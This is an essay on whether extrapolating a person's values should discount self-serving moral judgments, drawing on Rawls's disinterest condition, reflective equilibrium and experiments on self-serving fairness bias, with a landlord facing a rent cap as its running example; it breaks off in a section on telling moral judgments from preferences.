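# Discounting self-interested moral judgments when extrapolating a person's values

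## What does Rawls's disinterest condition exclude, and why?

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would value if she were better informed and had reflected for longer. People do a modest version of this whenever they act for someone who cannot speak for himself. For example, a daughter choosing a treatment for her unconscious father tries to work out what he would want if he knew what the doctors know. More ambitious versions cover a person's whole moral outlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to all of humanity, and a very advanced AI would act on what people's extrapolated wishes have in common.

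Every version of value extrapolation needs a starting point, and the obvious one is the person's present judgments. But some of these are made in haste or anger or rest on false beliefs, and some suspiciously favor the person making them. John Rawls (1921–2002), the American political philosopher, faced the same problem in his search for principles of justice. Part of his answer was the disinterest condition, which requires starting from judgments whose makers do not stand to gain or lose by them. Whether value extrapolation should adopt this condition depends on what Rawls meant it to exclude, and on whether his reasons still hold when the aim is to find out what one particular person values.

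Marta owns a block of flats in a city that is debating a rent cap. She judges that the cap would be unjust, which is a moral judgment that would save her money if the city accepted it. She would also like higher rents. This is a personal preference, because she wants them for her own life and does not claim that others ought to agree. And she thinks that her son, who is looking for a place, should get a vacant flat before a stranger does. This is a partial judgment, which gives extra weight to the person's own family, friends or group. Anyone who extrapolates Marta's values has to decide how to treat each of these, and Rawls's condition applies to them quite differently.

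### Reflective equilibrium and considered judgments

The disinterest condition is part of a larger method, which T. M. Scanlon describes in "Rawls on Justification", his chapter in Freeman's *The Cambridge Companion to Rawls* (2003). One starts by collecting considered judgments, which are moral judgments made in conditions that favour getting them right. Then one looks for principles that account for them, meaning that someone who applied the principles without consulting her own sense of what is just would reach the same verdicts. The first attempt is unlikely to fit, so one goes back and forth, giving up some judgments and amending some principles, until the two no longer conflict, a state called reflective equilibrium.

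Suppose Marta tries this. Besides her view of the cap, she is convinced that the city wronged her neighbour when it took his garden for a road and paid him nothing. Both judgments fit the principle that nobody may reduce the value of another person's property without compensation. But she also thinks the city was right to make landlords install fire doors, which conflicts with the principle because the doors cost her a good deal and nobody compensated her. The method leaves her to choose between narrowing the principle to exempt safety rules and deciding that she was wrong about the cap.

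How far such reflection can change her judgments depends on what she gets to consider. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes two kinds of reflective equilibrium, which he elsewhere calls narrow and wide. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that more or less match what she already thinks, and she ends up with her existing outlook, with the irregularities smoothed out. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every conception to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her sense of justice may shift radically. Rawls thinks the wide kind is the one that matters for moral philosophy, though he doubts that anyone can reach it. Wide equilibrium is also the natural model for value extrapolation, since a person who has heard all the arguments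 is better informed and has reflected a great deal.

If every judgment is open to revision, though, it is fair to ask why any should be excluded at the start. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive alternative, which it illustrates with David Lewis's view that intuitions and theories are all just opinions and that the philosopher's task is to bring them all into equilibrium. Most moral philosophers nevertheless follow Rawls and admit only considered judgments.

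Excluding such judgments at the start makes practical sense, because a bad one can influence a person's other views before anyone reviews it. Marta may accept the property principle because of her verdict on the cap, and the principle then counts against her tolerance of fire doors. Her verdict could even count twice, if she built a general theory of ownership out of her feelings about the cap and then cited the theory as independent support for the principle. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a constraint against roughly this, requiring background theories to draw on judgments other than those they help to support.

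### The two tests of 1951

The disinterest condition goes back to *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), where Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people whose interests conflict. He proposes to look for principles in the verdicts of people who judge well, so he has to say who those people are and which of their verdicts count. He lists seven requirements for the verdicts, five of which don't concern the judge's stake in the case. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judge must inquire carefully into the facts and give everyone concerned a fair hearing before reaching a verdict. She must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must reach the same one on similar cases. She must also not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wants to use the verdicts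 to test principles.

The remaining two tests make up the disinterest condition. The judge must be immune from all the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her judgment. For example, Rawls says, nobody will punish her for deciding one way rather than another. She must also not stand to gain by her decision "in any immediate and personal way". Rawls says these tests are meant to exclude judgments in which a person must weigh the merit of one of her own interests. His one-line justification is that fear and partiality are recognised obstructions to determining what is just. Read strictly, immunity from all consequences would rule out gains as well as losses, making the no-gain test redundant. But the punishment example suggests that the immunity test is meant to guard against fear and the no-gain test against partiality.

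Marta plainly fails the no-gain test. If the city accepts her view of the cap, her rents can rise, which is an immediate and personal gain. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares in a housing company would probably pass, because his gain is remote and too small for him to notice. Marta's judgment about her son is harder to place because the gain goes to him. Rawls names partiality as an obstruction to justice, which seems to exclude her judgment, but his stated test covers only what the judge herself stands to gain.

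In the same paper, Rawls also requires a competent judge to have "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, preferably from having experienced the goods at stake in her own life, so he did not want judges with no connection to the dispute. The more interests she knows in this way, the better she meets the requirement. Nobody can live every life, so she has to imagine the rest, and she must give each interest the care she would give it if it were her own. This requirement counts in Marta's favor, because she knows what it is like to get a bill for a new boiler in a month when two flats stand empty. A philosopher with a paid-off house and no tenants easily passes the no-gain test but may know nothing about either side.

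Rawls can require both competence and the absence of a stake because he assesses competence for the person and stakes for each judgment. Marta may be a competent judge whose verdict counts on a cap in a city where she owns nothing, but not on the cap in her own city. Former tenants and retired landlords also have the knowledge without the stake. Still, the people who know an interest best very often have it now, so excluding judgments by people with a stake will tend to leave fewer experienced judges. The paper does not discuss this drawback.

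The two tests were only part of Rawls's protection against bias. He expected individual predilections to cancel out once the principles had to fit many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. This is reasonable if the group includes tenants as well as landlords. He also allowed that biased judgments might slip through and come to light later. When a well-supported principle clashes with a considered judgment, he writes, it is desirable though not essential to find an explanation, such as a mistaken belief about the facts or a narrow bias. Someone extrapolating one person's values can still look for such explanations, but has no other people's judgments to offset that person's biases. Marta's leanings all point the same way, so the initial screening matters more in her case than it did in Rawls's scheme.

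### The later, looser versions

*A Theory of Justice* reduces the seven requirements to a paragraph. Rawls writes that we can discard judgments we make with hesitation, and that those we make when upset, frightened or standing "to gain one way or the other can be left aside", because they are likely to be mistaken or to reflect an excessive attention to our own interests. Whoever makes the remaining judgments presumably has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision, or at least no desire to avoid one. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* links these conditions to the earlier concerns. Ability requires reasonable information, opportunity requires that one is not scared or upset, and desire concerns whether one stands to gain or lose. When Rawls restated his theory late in life, he weakened the motive condition again, asking only that the judge have no apparent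 interest in judging badly and that the familiar temptations be absent. He notes that the positions of referees and umpires encourage impartiality, so their verdicts come close to considered judgments.

Unlike in 1951, Rawls does not treat immunity from consequences as a separate test in these later texts. He keeps only its emotional side, in the remark about fright. He also replaces the strict "it is required" with "can be left aside", which is a permission. The new word "excessive" matters a good deal, because Rawls objects to Marta giving her own income too much weight when she thinks about the cap, not to her counting it at all. Her income is one of the interests that a just rent policy would have to weigh.

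*A Theory of Justice* also drops the limit to "immediate and personal" gains, which makes the condition hard to apply literally. The book is about the basic structure of society, including its constitution, markets and system of property, and everyone stands to gain or lose by how these turn out. Rawls's favourite examples of firm convictions are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Almost any believer benefits when others accept the judgment about intolerance, and the condition, applied literally, would also set aside what a person of colour thinks about racial discrimination. Rawls cannot have wanted that. The charitable reading is that he offered the condition as a rule of thumb for spotting bad judgments and did not specify its limits.

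### A sign and the thing it is a sign of

Some of this trouble comes from confusing two properties of judgments. A self-favouring judgment would benefit the judge if others accepted it, whatever caused her to hold it. A self-interested judgment is one she holds because it benefits her. Marta's view of the cap is certainly self-favouring, as her rent book and the text of the proposal are enough to show. Whether it is also self-interested depends on why she holds it. She may have formed it at twenty, as a tenant, after watching a rent-controlled street decay, and never changed her mind, or she may have had no opinion until she signed the mortgage.

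A judgment can also be self-interested without being self-favouring. Suppose a landlord praises the rent cap because doing so gets him invited to dinner in progressive circles. He would lose money if the city adopted the cap, so his judgment is not self-favouring, but it is self-interested because he holds it for what it brings him. A test for financial gain would not exclude it.

Rawls tests for the self-favouring property, but his reasons for doing so concern the self-interested one. He looks at the judge's circumstances, such as whether she stands to gain and whether anyone will punish her, and justifies this by citing influences on her judgment: fear, partiality, and excessive attention to her own interests. So he treats a personal stake as a sign that self-interest may be influencing the judgment. A remark in the 1951 paper may explain why he takes this indirect approach. Rawls says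 there that his method doesn't need a theory of what actually causes people's moral judgments, and he leaves that question to psychology and sociology. Filtering out self-interested judgments would require such a theory for each person, while checking for a stake requires only facts that a bystander can verify.

Courts work on the same basis. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when the company comes before her, and nobody has to prove that the shares would have swayed her. This rule does little harm, because another judge can take the case. In value extrapolation, someone who sets aside Marta's view of the cap has no such substitute. He cannot use her neighbour's view, because the neighbour's values are not the ones he is looking for. He has to rely on Marta's other judgments, such as her views on caps elsewhere, on fire doors and the garden, and on what people owe each other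 in general. He can also put invented cases to her. Rawls did not allow this in 1951, but philosophers who pursue wide reflective equilibrium use thought experiments freely. But if these other judgments have little bearing on rents, wrongly discarding the one about the cap loses something that he cannot replace.

The condition doesn't exclude Marta's wish for higher rents, because it applies to moral judgments and her wish is a preference. The wish favours her, as people's wishes for their own lives usually do. An extrapolation that excluded whatever benefits her would keep her opinions about strangers but leave out what she wants for her own life.

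### The veil of ignorance is something else

Rawls's disinterest condition differs from his later veil of ignorance, though it can look like an early version of it. Both keep self-interest from biasing the result, but they do so at different points and by nearly opposite means.

The veil is part of what Rawls calls the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose the principles of justice for their society. As Scanlon describes it, the parties don't know their talents, the economic circumstances of their birth, or their conceptions of a good life. They are rational and want to do as well as possible for themselves or for those they represent. Rawls keeps this motive but removes the knowledge they would need to choose principles that favor their own position. Behind the veil, Marta would still care about how she fares, but she would not know whether she was voting on her income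 or on her rent.

The disinterest condition sorts judgments that actual people have made, knowing who they are and what they own, into those to start from and those to leave aside. It involves no imagined choosers and takes nothing away from what Marta knows. Rawls also uses the word "disinterested" in his account of the veil, but in a different sense. The parties in *A Theory of Justice* are "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. A judge who was disinterested in that sense would judge poorly, since Rawls asks judges for sympathetic knowledge of everybody's interests.

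The veil of ignorance also depends on considered judgments, because Rawls defends the design of the original position by reflective equilibrium. He includes the veil because it would be unfair to choose principles just because they benefit one economic class or religious group, and Scanlon points out that this is itself one of our considered judgments. In value extrapolation, the disinterest condition would remove Marta's judgment about the cap without replacing it, whereas a veil would replace it with what she would choose if she did not know her position. Psychologists have tried to elicit such choices in experiments.

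### What the condition is for: two readings

Scanlon finds two accounts in Rawls of what self-interest distorts judgment away from, so the distortion that has so far sounded like one reason for the condition gives two. Each account belongs to a different way of understanding what reflective equilibrium is supposed to achieve.

On the deliberative reading, the method is a way of deciding what to believe about justice, so considered judgments are the ones most likely to be correct. Marta's stake is a problem because it can interfere with how she assesses the morally relevant facts. She may give the boiler bill its full weight and forget the letter from which a family of four learns they can no longer afford to stay.

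On the descriptive reading, the method characterises the conception of justice a person already has. Rawls encourages this reading when he compares moral theory to linguistics. A linguist tries to state the rules behind a native speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences. She ignores what the speaker mumbles when half asleep, because it is poor evidence of what he knows about his language. Similarly, considered judgments are those in which, as Rawls puts it, "our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". On this reading, Marta's stake is a problem because it may obscure her own sense of justice. This presupposes that she has a fairly settled one. Scanlon notes that one can either assume this or treat it as a hypothesis, and check whether a person's responses do become regular once fear, haste and self-interest are removed.

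The two readings usually lead to the same recommendation, but they differ when a person's settled outlook is bad. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* observes that a person can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge rightly and still be grossly wrong, with complete confidence. Suppose that Marta, calm, well informed and with nothing to gain, holds that tenants as a class deserve less say in how a city is run. Her judgment is excellent evidence of what she values, even though it is worthless as a guide to justice.

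An old objection to reflective equilibrium also affects the two readings differently. Scanlon quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who held that some of the beliefs one starts with must be credible for a reason beyond their coherence and the fact that one holds them. Otherwise an astrologer could make his beliefs about the stars consistent and be no closer to the truth. This is a serious challenge to the deliberative reading, though Scanlon replies that astrology depends on false causal claims about physics and psychology, while Rawls holds that morality has no controversial commitments of that sort. It doesn't challenge the descriptive reading, which only requires an accurate account of what the astrologer believes, even if those beliefs are false.

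Value extrapolation relies on the descriptive reading because the aim is to find out what Marta would value. Her judgments have special standing only because they are evidence about her. If the aim were to find out whether rent caps are unjust, there would be no special reason to consult her. One could ask economists and moral philosophers, or a thousand people with no property, and treat her opinion as one among theirs.

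Scanlon, though, thinks that the deliberative reading is primary. If considered judgments were mere data about a person, he argues, a clash between a principle and a judgment would be settled by which principle fit the larger number of judgments. On Rawls's view, a person who sees what her judgments commit her to may change her mind about them, even when the principle fits perfectly, and only she can do that. Extrapolation has to respect this point, since it describes a person deliberating. In the imagined reflection, Marta is asking whether the cap is unjust rather than what she thinks about it, and at some stage she may well ask whether the money has influenced her judgment. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends the method partly on the ground that background theories and other people's beliefs help to clear considered judgments of bias and prejudice. If Marta's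 own reflection would do this, then a discount, meaning any reduction of a judgment's influence on the extrapolation, would only anticipate what she would do herself.

The descriptive reading also makes exclusion riskier. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports an argument from Joseph Raz that discarding hesitant judgments, as Rawls does, seems self-defeating if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity, because it ignores part of what that capacity produces. The entry adds the example of a man with far-right commitments who feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. Discarding his unconfident judgments would make the description of him less accurate.

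The argument partly carries over to judgments that favour the judge. Marta's view of the cap may faithfully express how she thinks about property, in which case leaving it out would distort the picture of her values in the way Raz fears. But the man with the hesitant judgment knows that he is unsure and will hold it loosely as he reflects, whereas a self-interested judgment can feel as certain as any other and so pass Rawls's confidence test. Neither Marta nor anyone extrapolating her values could tell from how her judgment feels to her that the rents had produced it. They would need evidence from outside her own mind about how strongly a stake of this kind moves people's moral judgments.

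## How far does self-interest bend moral judgment?

We can't rerun Marta's life to compare what she would think of the rent cap as a landlord and as a tenant, but experimenters can make a similar comparison between groups. They take people who have no connection to a dispute, randomly assign each of them a side, and ask everyone what would be fair. Because the sides are assigned randomly, the two groups should start out with much the same views, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from the sides they were given.

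### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments of this kind use a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues ran the first version in 1993, according to a review of experimental law and economics (McAdams 1998). They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony, made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and allowed them half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the plaintiff would get what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, which was $30,560, a figure the students did not know. Before bargaining, each student wrote down what settlement would be fair and what he or she thought the judge had awarded.

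Students playing the plaintiff put a fair settlement $17,709 higher on average than students playing the defendant, although both groups had the same information. That gap was more than half of what the judge actually awarded, and it was larger than the $14,527 gap between the two groups' guesses at the award. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, so the disagreement about fairness amounted to $1.77 in real money.

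Pairs who disagreed more about fairness also settled less often. This could mean that the bias prevents settlements, or that stubborn people both claim more and concede less. To separate these explanations, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, told some students their roles before they read the testimony and others only afterwards, just before bargaining. McAdams reports that 72% of pairs settled when they learned their roles first, and 94% when they learned them late.

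McAdams adds that the two sides' estimates differed only when they knew their roles first. That result was almost inevitable, because students in the late-role condition wrote down their estimates before they had roles, according to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes by the economist Autor (2006), and so had no side to favour. The settlement rate is the informative result. Once these students knew their roles, they had as much reason as the others to see the case in their own favour, and half an hour to do so, yet nearly all of them reached a deal. Autor writes that the hypothesis behind the design is that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

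If that is right, it matters whether Marta formed her view of rent caps as a tenant or as an owner. She would have considered every fact about rents with her own rental income in mind only if she was already an owner.

However, the timing result is less certain than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when people knew their roles first, but by much less than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems too favorable. They also found that people who knew their roles gave more weight to the legal arguments for their own side, and in their analysis this accounted for the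 whole fall in settlements.

Other experiments by members of the group suggest when the bias grows and shrinks. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself, and the stronger this bias was, the longer the strike lasted. More complex cases increased the bias, while bargaining with the other side reduced it. History between the parties can also increase it. In a two-stage experiment by Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019), pairs whose earlier dealings had left one of them richer later disagreed about fair compensation in a new dispute.

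### Choosing the principle that pays

A lawsuit has so many facts that each side can find some that favor it. People also tend to judge in their own favor in cases with hardly any facts, provided that more than one principle of fairness applies.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) summarises an early experiment of this sort, which David Messick and Keith Sentis ran in 1979. Participants imagined that they and another person had done a task, one working seven hours and the other ten, and that the seven-hour worker had been paid $25. They were then asked how much the ten-hour worker should get. Participants who imagined being the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

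Paying both people at the same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, almost exactly what the ten-hour workers asked for. Paying both the same total would give that worker $25. The seven-hour workers' average was nearly halfway between these amounts. So on average they accepted that more work deserves more money, even though the other person would then be paid more than them, and they moved only part of the way toward equal total pay, which favored them. The two groups' averages differed by $4.95, or about 15% of the pay in question.

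No real money depended on the answer in that experiment, but *Equity or equality?* (DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments with real payments. One player divided money with a partner, either equally or in proportion to the work each had done. Players preferred whichever rule paid them more, and they also judged that rule to be fairer and more moral. Their opinions could shift within minutes, as they learned their role and therefore which rule would pay them more.

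In one version, however, the two players did the same amount of work, so the player who divided the pay, called the Typist, could no longer use proportional pay as an excuse to take more. Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* reports that 78% of Typists then shared equally, and that their moral judgments stopped shifting in their own favour. The researchers attribute this to people wanting both to benefit and to persuade others that they are in the right. Bicchieri and Mercier develop a similar hypothesis in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*, that people favour the convenient norm when they can publicly defend it as reasonable, which requires that at least some bystanders would accept the defence.

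This limit matters for the rent cap, which leaves plenty of room for reasonable disagreement. Marta can argue that a cap takes her property without compensation, or that it discourages building and so hurts future tenants. Her stake might well move her from one reasonable view to another. It is much less likely to convince her that she may cut off a tenant's heating to get him out, even though she could make just as much money that way.

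Self-interest can also bias judgments of other people's conduct, though less obviously. *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) reports three experiments in which participants watched someone break a rule or cheat for gain. Participants judged this much more leniently when they profited from it themselves. The profit made them like the cheat, and the liking explained the leniency. When the experimenters gave them a reason to dislike the cheat, the leniency disappeared. A person biased in this way thinks the cheat isn't so bad, without having the money in mind when she judges him.

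A person's finances can affect even judgments from which she gains nothing. *Poor people judge more harshly* (Bownds, 2014) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which researchers led some participants to see themselves as short of money by changing the scale on which they reported their income, so that the same income looked low. These participants condemned harmful acts more severely, but not harmless ones, apparently because they felt more vulnerable. Rawls's no-gain test would not detect this effect, since none of them stood to gain from condemning anybody.

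### The average and the individual

The plaintiffs were assigned their role at random and did not choose it out of a prior belief in large settlements, so the role must have caused their higher average. A survey of real landlords could not show that being a landlord caused their views, because people who already think highly of property rights may be more inclined to buy flats.

Each student answered only once, in one role, so we cannot tell which of the plaintiffs would have answered differently as defendants. The average in the pay experiment also fits two very different explanations. Every seven-hour worker might have lowered the figure they called fair by about five dollars. But the numbers would be nearly the same if a little under half of them had switched from equal hourly pay to equal total pay, a change of more than ten dollars each, and the rest had not changed their answers. In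 the second case, most of the people with a stake would have given the same answer without it, so discounting all their judgments would be wrong in most cases.

In *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, 34 people each divided money several times, sometimes after contributing more to the total than their partner and sometimes after contributing less. When they had contributed more, they kept 64% on average, so they gave at least some weight to contribution. When they had contributed less, they kept 46%, which was a larger share than they had contributed and statistically indistinguishable from an equal split. Because the same people made both sets of choices, the comparison can show which individuals switched principles. But they were choosing how much to keep, and a person can take half while thinking that she deserves less.

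A gap between two sides also doesn't show where the unbiased answer lies. If plaintiffs say $40,000 and defendants say $22,000, self-interest may have raised the plaintiffs' figure, lowered the defendants', or both. The judge's award can be used to check the predictions but not the fairness judgments, since a judge can be unfair too. Finding an unbiased fairness judgment would take a third group with no side, such as the students in 1995 who gave their estimates before they had roles.

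These experiments may manipulate more than self-interest. A student assigned to be the plaintiff might earn an extra dollar or two, but she also gets a named side and an opponent. Lawyers have those too, even though the claim isn't theirs. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 law students to act as counsel for one side or the other of an injury case, note that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness in lawyers and law students who represent someone else. Spamann (2024) relays a warning that being a party and being an advocate may involve different psychological processes, so we can't simply apply results from one to the other. Still, if arguing for a side is enough to bias people's sense of fairness, some of the gap in the motorcycle case probably comes from that rather than from the money.

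This is less of a worry for the pay experiment and the division games, where nobody argues a case. Marta, though, has far more than $1.77 at stake, and she may also have spent the past year arguing against the cap at meetings of the landlords' association.

### Do people believe what they say?

The plaintiffs may have known that $20,000 was fair and written down $35,000 to improve their bargaining position. If so, the remedy for biased answers would be to ask people in private and give them no reason to lie.

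The experimenters took several precautions against insincere answers. In 1993 they told the students that the other side would never see the estimates, so inflating them could not help in the negotiation. In 1995, according to Autor's notes, they asked what a neutral third party would consider fair and paid a dollar to anyone whose prediction came within $5,000 of the judge's award. The dollar was a small sum, but the other stakes were small too. A plaintiff who expected $25,000 but wrote down $45,000 would have expected to lose the bonus and gain nothing in return.

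The students also acted on their predictions when doing so cost them money. In *Creating Convergence*, both sides paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 among pairs who settled, compared with $41,800 among pairs who never settled. Students who kept paying fees rather than settle presumably believed they would do better before the judge.

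All this is good evidence that the predictions were sincere. The evidence is weaker for the fairness judgments, because nobody can pay a bonus for the correct answer to a moral question. Privacy removes the reason to deceive the other side, but a student may still want to look consistent to the experimenter or to herself. Babcock and colleagues also concede that some students may have acted like greedy litigants because they thought the experiment called for it. But the same students' fairness judgments leaned the same way as their predictions and were just as private, so it would be odd if only the predictions were sincere.

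Marta's values are harder to extrapolate if she is sincere. If she were lying about the cap, someone extrapolating her values could set her statement aside and look for what she really thought. But if she means it, she may have no other opinion to find, and asking her more carefully or in confidence would only get the same answer.

### Warnings and counterarguments

Reflection may not remove this bias. One attempt to remove it worked and others failed, and the failures are as instructive as the success.

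Babcock and colleagues had already tried telling people about the bias, but this changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. The students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased and thought that they themselves were immune. If an extrapolation has Marta learn about these experiments and then ask herself whether her rents have influenced her, she might well conclude that only the other landlords are biased.

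More information may not help either. Babcock and Loewenstein's review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, and more information gives a person more chances to pick out what suits her. McAdams notes that the 1995 paper draws the uncomfortable conclusion that giving both sides more information could make settlement less likely. This is a particular problem for value extrapolation, which relies on making the person better informed. If Marta reads ten studies of rent control but scrutinizes only the five that favour it, she will learn more without becoming less biased.

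Experience doesn't offer much protection against this bias either. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) reports an experiment in which the only people who were too optimistic about the outcome were those playing a role they knew from long experience. Rawls wanted judges with first-hand knowledge of the interests in conflict, but this result suggests that such knowledge can come with its own bias.

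Having people list the weaknesses of their own case did work. *Creating Convergence* reports an experiment with 98 business students, in 49 pairs, who negotiated the motorcycle case for points toward a course grade. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read a short text about how disputants overlook the weaknesses of their case and then get a worse ruling than they expected. They then listed the weaknesses of their own case. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the 26 pairs who made no list. Only 4% of the pairs with lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The pairs with lists also ran up about half as much in legal fees as the others.

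Babcock and colleagues conclude that the bias was gone, but 23 pairs are too few to establish that. The standard error on the remaining gap is about $6,100, so the result is consistent with no bias but also with a gap of over $16,000. The short text may have helped too. Plaintiffs read that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants read that awards are often higher, so some students may just have adjusted their guesses to match. Still, the earlier failure of warnings suggests that the lists accounted for most of the effect. A limitation that matters more here is that the published comparison covers predictions of what the judge would do, and doesn't show whether the students also came closer together on what was fair.

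Even with these doubts, the finding suggests how to set up the reflection in an extrapolation. Asking Marta to write down the five best arguments for the cap, and what she would say to a tenant who made them, is more likely to help than asking her whether she is biased, which is probably useless. It also lets her decide whether to change her mind.

### Real stakes and political attitudes

Students bargaining over a couple of dollars have much less at stake than a landlord with a mortgage, but some of the same researchers also studied people with real stakes. Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein surveyed negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who commonly argue about pay by pointing to other districts. The two sides disagreed about which districts were comparable, each in its own favor, and these disagreements were correlated with strikes. Autor lists three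 weaknesses of the study for his students: the negotiators may have answered strategically, some third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes, and the researchers didn't assign the negotiators to sides.

For a long time, political scientists thought that real stakes affected public opinion less reliably than laboratory stakes affected judgment. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed surveys of Americans and found that self-interest usually had little effect on their views on policy. For example, white parents whose children faced busing to integrated schools were hardly more opposed to it than other white people were. Party, ideology and racial attitudes predicted opinions much better. The exceptions were cases where the stake was large and obvious, such as when homeowners voted on a cut in their property taxes.

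Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban (one of DeScioli's co-authors) came to a very different conclusion in their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014). They found that people's interests explain much of their political views. Income predicts opinions on redistribution. The strongest opposition to policies that help disadvantaged groups into jobs and colleges comes from the less educated members of the dominant group, who have the most to lose from new competitors.

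Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an interest. Sears and Funk counted only fairly immediate effects on the material well-being of a person or her close family. They left out status, ways of life, and benefits to a wider group, so by their definition a man who opposed immigration because he feared for his standing was not showing self-interest. Weeden and Kurzban find self-interest in more cases because they count nearly anything that helps people reach their everyday goals, including social position, sexual and family life, and the fortunes of friends and allies.

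They also disagree about statistics. Researchers often measure the effect of self-interest by comparing people who have the same party and ideology but different stakes. Weeden and Kurzban object that party and ideology may themselves be products of interest. If Marta joined a party of low taxes and strong property rights after she bought her building, then comparing her only with other members of that party hides part of the building's effect on her opinions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to everyone, because some people inherit a party from their parents long before they own anything. Researchers can't tell from surveys taken at a single moment how much of a person's ideology came before her interests and how much came after.

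Neither side's evidence conflicts with the laboratory results. The experiments give people a stake that they can see and count, and most policies don't. A voter may have no idea whether a trade agreement will cost her money, so self-interest can't sway her opinion of it. But Marta can work out to the nearest hundred what a rent cap would cost her, and in cases like hers even Sears and Funk found that self-interest affects people's views.

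Whether her other opinions are suspect depends largely on whose definition of self-interest we use. On the narrow definition, her view of the cap is suspect, but her views on immigration, marriage and schools mostly aren't. On the wide one, a diligent investigator could find some interest of hers behind almost all of her politics, and if he set aside every such judgment, he would have very little left to extrapolate from.

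Another drawback of the surveys as evidence about moral judgment is that they usually ask whether people favour or oppose a policy. A landlord who ticks "oppose" next to a rent cap may think the cap is unjust, or may just not want it.

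## How can a moral judgment be told from a personal preference?

A landlord who just doesn't want a rent cap has expressed no view of justice that a financial interest could have distorted. So anyone who wants to discount Marta's moral judgments must first find out which of her statements are moral judgments.

The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that the word "moral" has two opposites. It can mean the opposite of immoral, which makes calling a judgment moral a form of praise, or the opposite of non-moral, which only means that the judgment is about morality rather than taste, prudence or law. We need the second sense here, since Marta could be badly wrong about the cap and still be making a moral judgment. Philosophers spent decades trying to define this sense and never came close to agreeing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.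 But they proposed several features for recognising a moral judgment, and psychologists later built tests out of some of them.

### Universalizability

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) held that a moral judgment commits a person to judging every similar case the same way, whoever is involved. If Marta thinks the cap is unjust to her, she must also think it unjust to the landlord across the street, whom she dislikes, and presumably she does. Her wish for higher rents doesn't commit her in this way, because she can want her own rents to go up while hoping that her sister's rent stays the same.

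Her statement that her son should get the vacant flat is about a particular person, so it fails as it stands. But she may be relying on a principle that doesn't mention anyone in particular, for example that parents with a flat to let may offer it to their own children first. One could ask what she would think if the landlord across the street turned her son away to house his own daughter. If she would find that unfair, she probably just wants her son to have a flat.

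This mark is too broad. "Nobody should cap the rents in twelve-flat brick buildings on corner plots" refers to no individual, yet it might apply only to Marta's building. Hare distinguished universal principles, which refer to no individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide class of cases, and required moral principles only to be universal. Preferences can also be universal, as when someone wants every old house in the world to keep its shutters.

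Hare's criterion may also exclude some genuine moral judgments. Alasdair MacIntyre, drawing on Sartre, argued that many moral judgments are not universalizable. Marta may feel that she has to keep housing an elderly tenant at a loss, but deny that another landlord in her place would have to. Hare's criterion would not count this as a moral judgment, although acting on it costs her money and it probably reveals more about her values than her view of the cap does.

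### Independence from authority and convention

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel based an experiment on some of the philosophers' criteria. He and his colleagues told children about one child pushing another off a swing, or about a child wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether the act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had no rule against it or if it happened in another school or country. Most children, often before they turned four, said that pushing would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only because of the rule. Turiel classified the first kind of answer as moral and the second as conventional.

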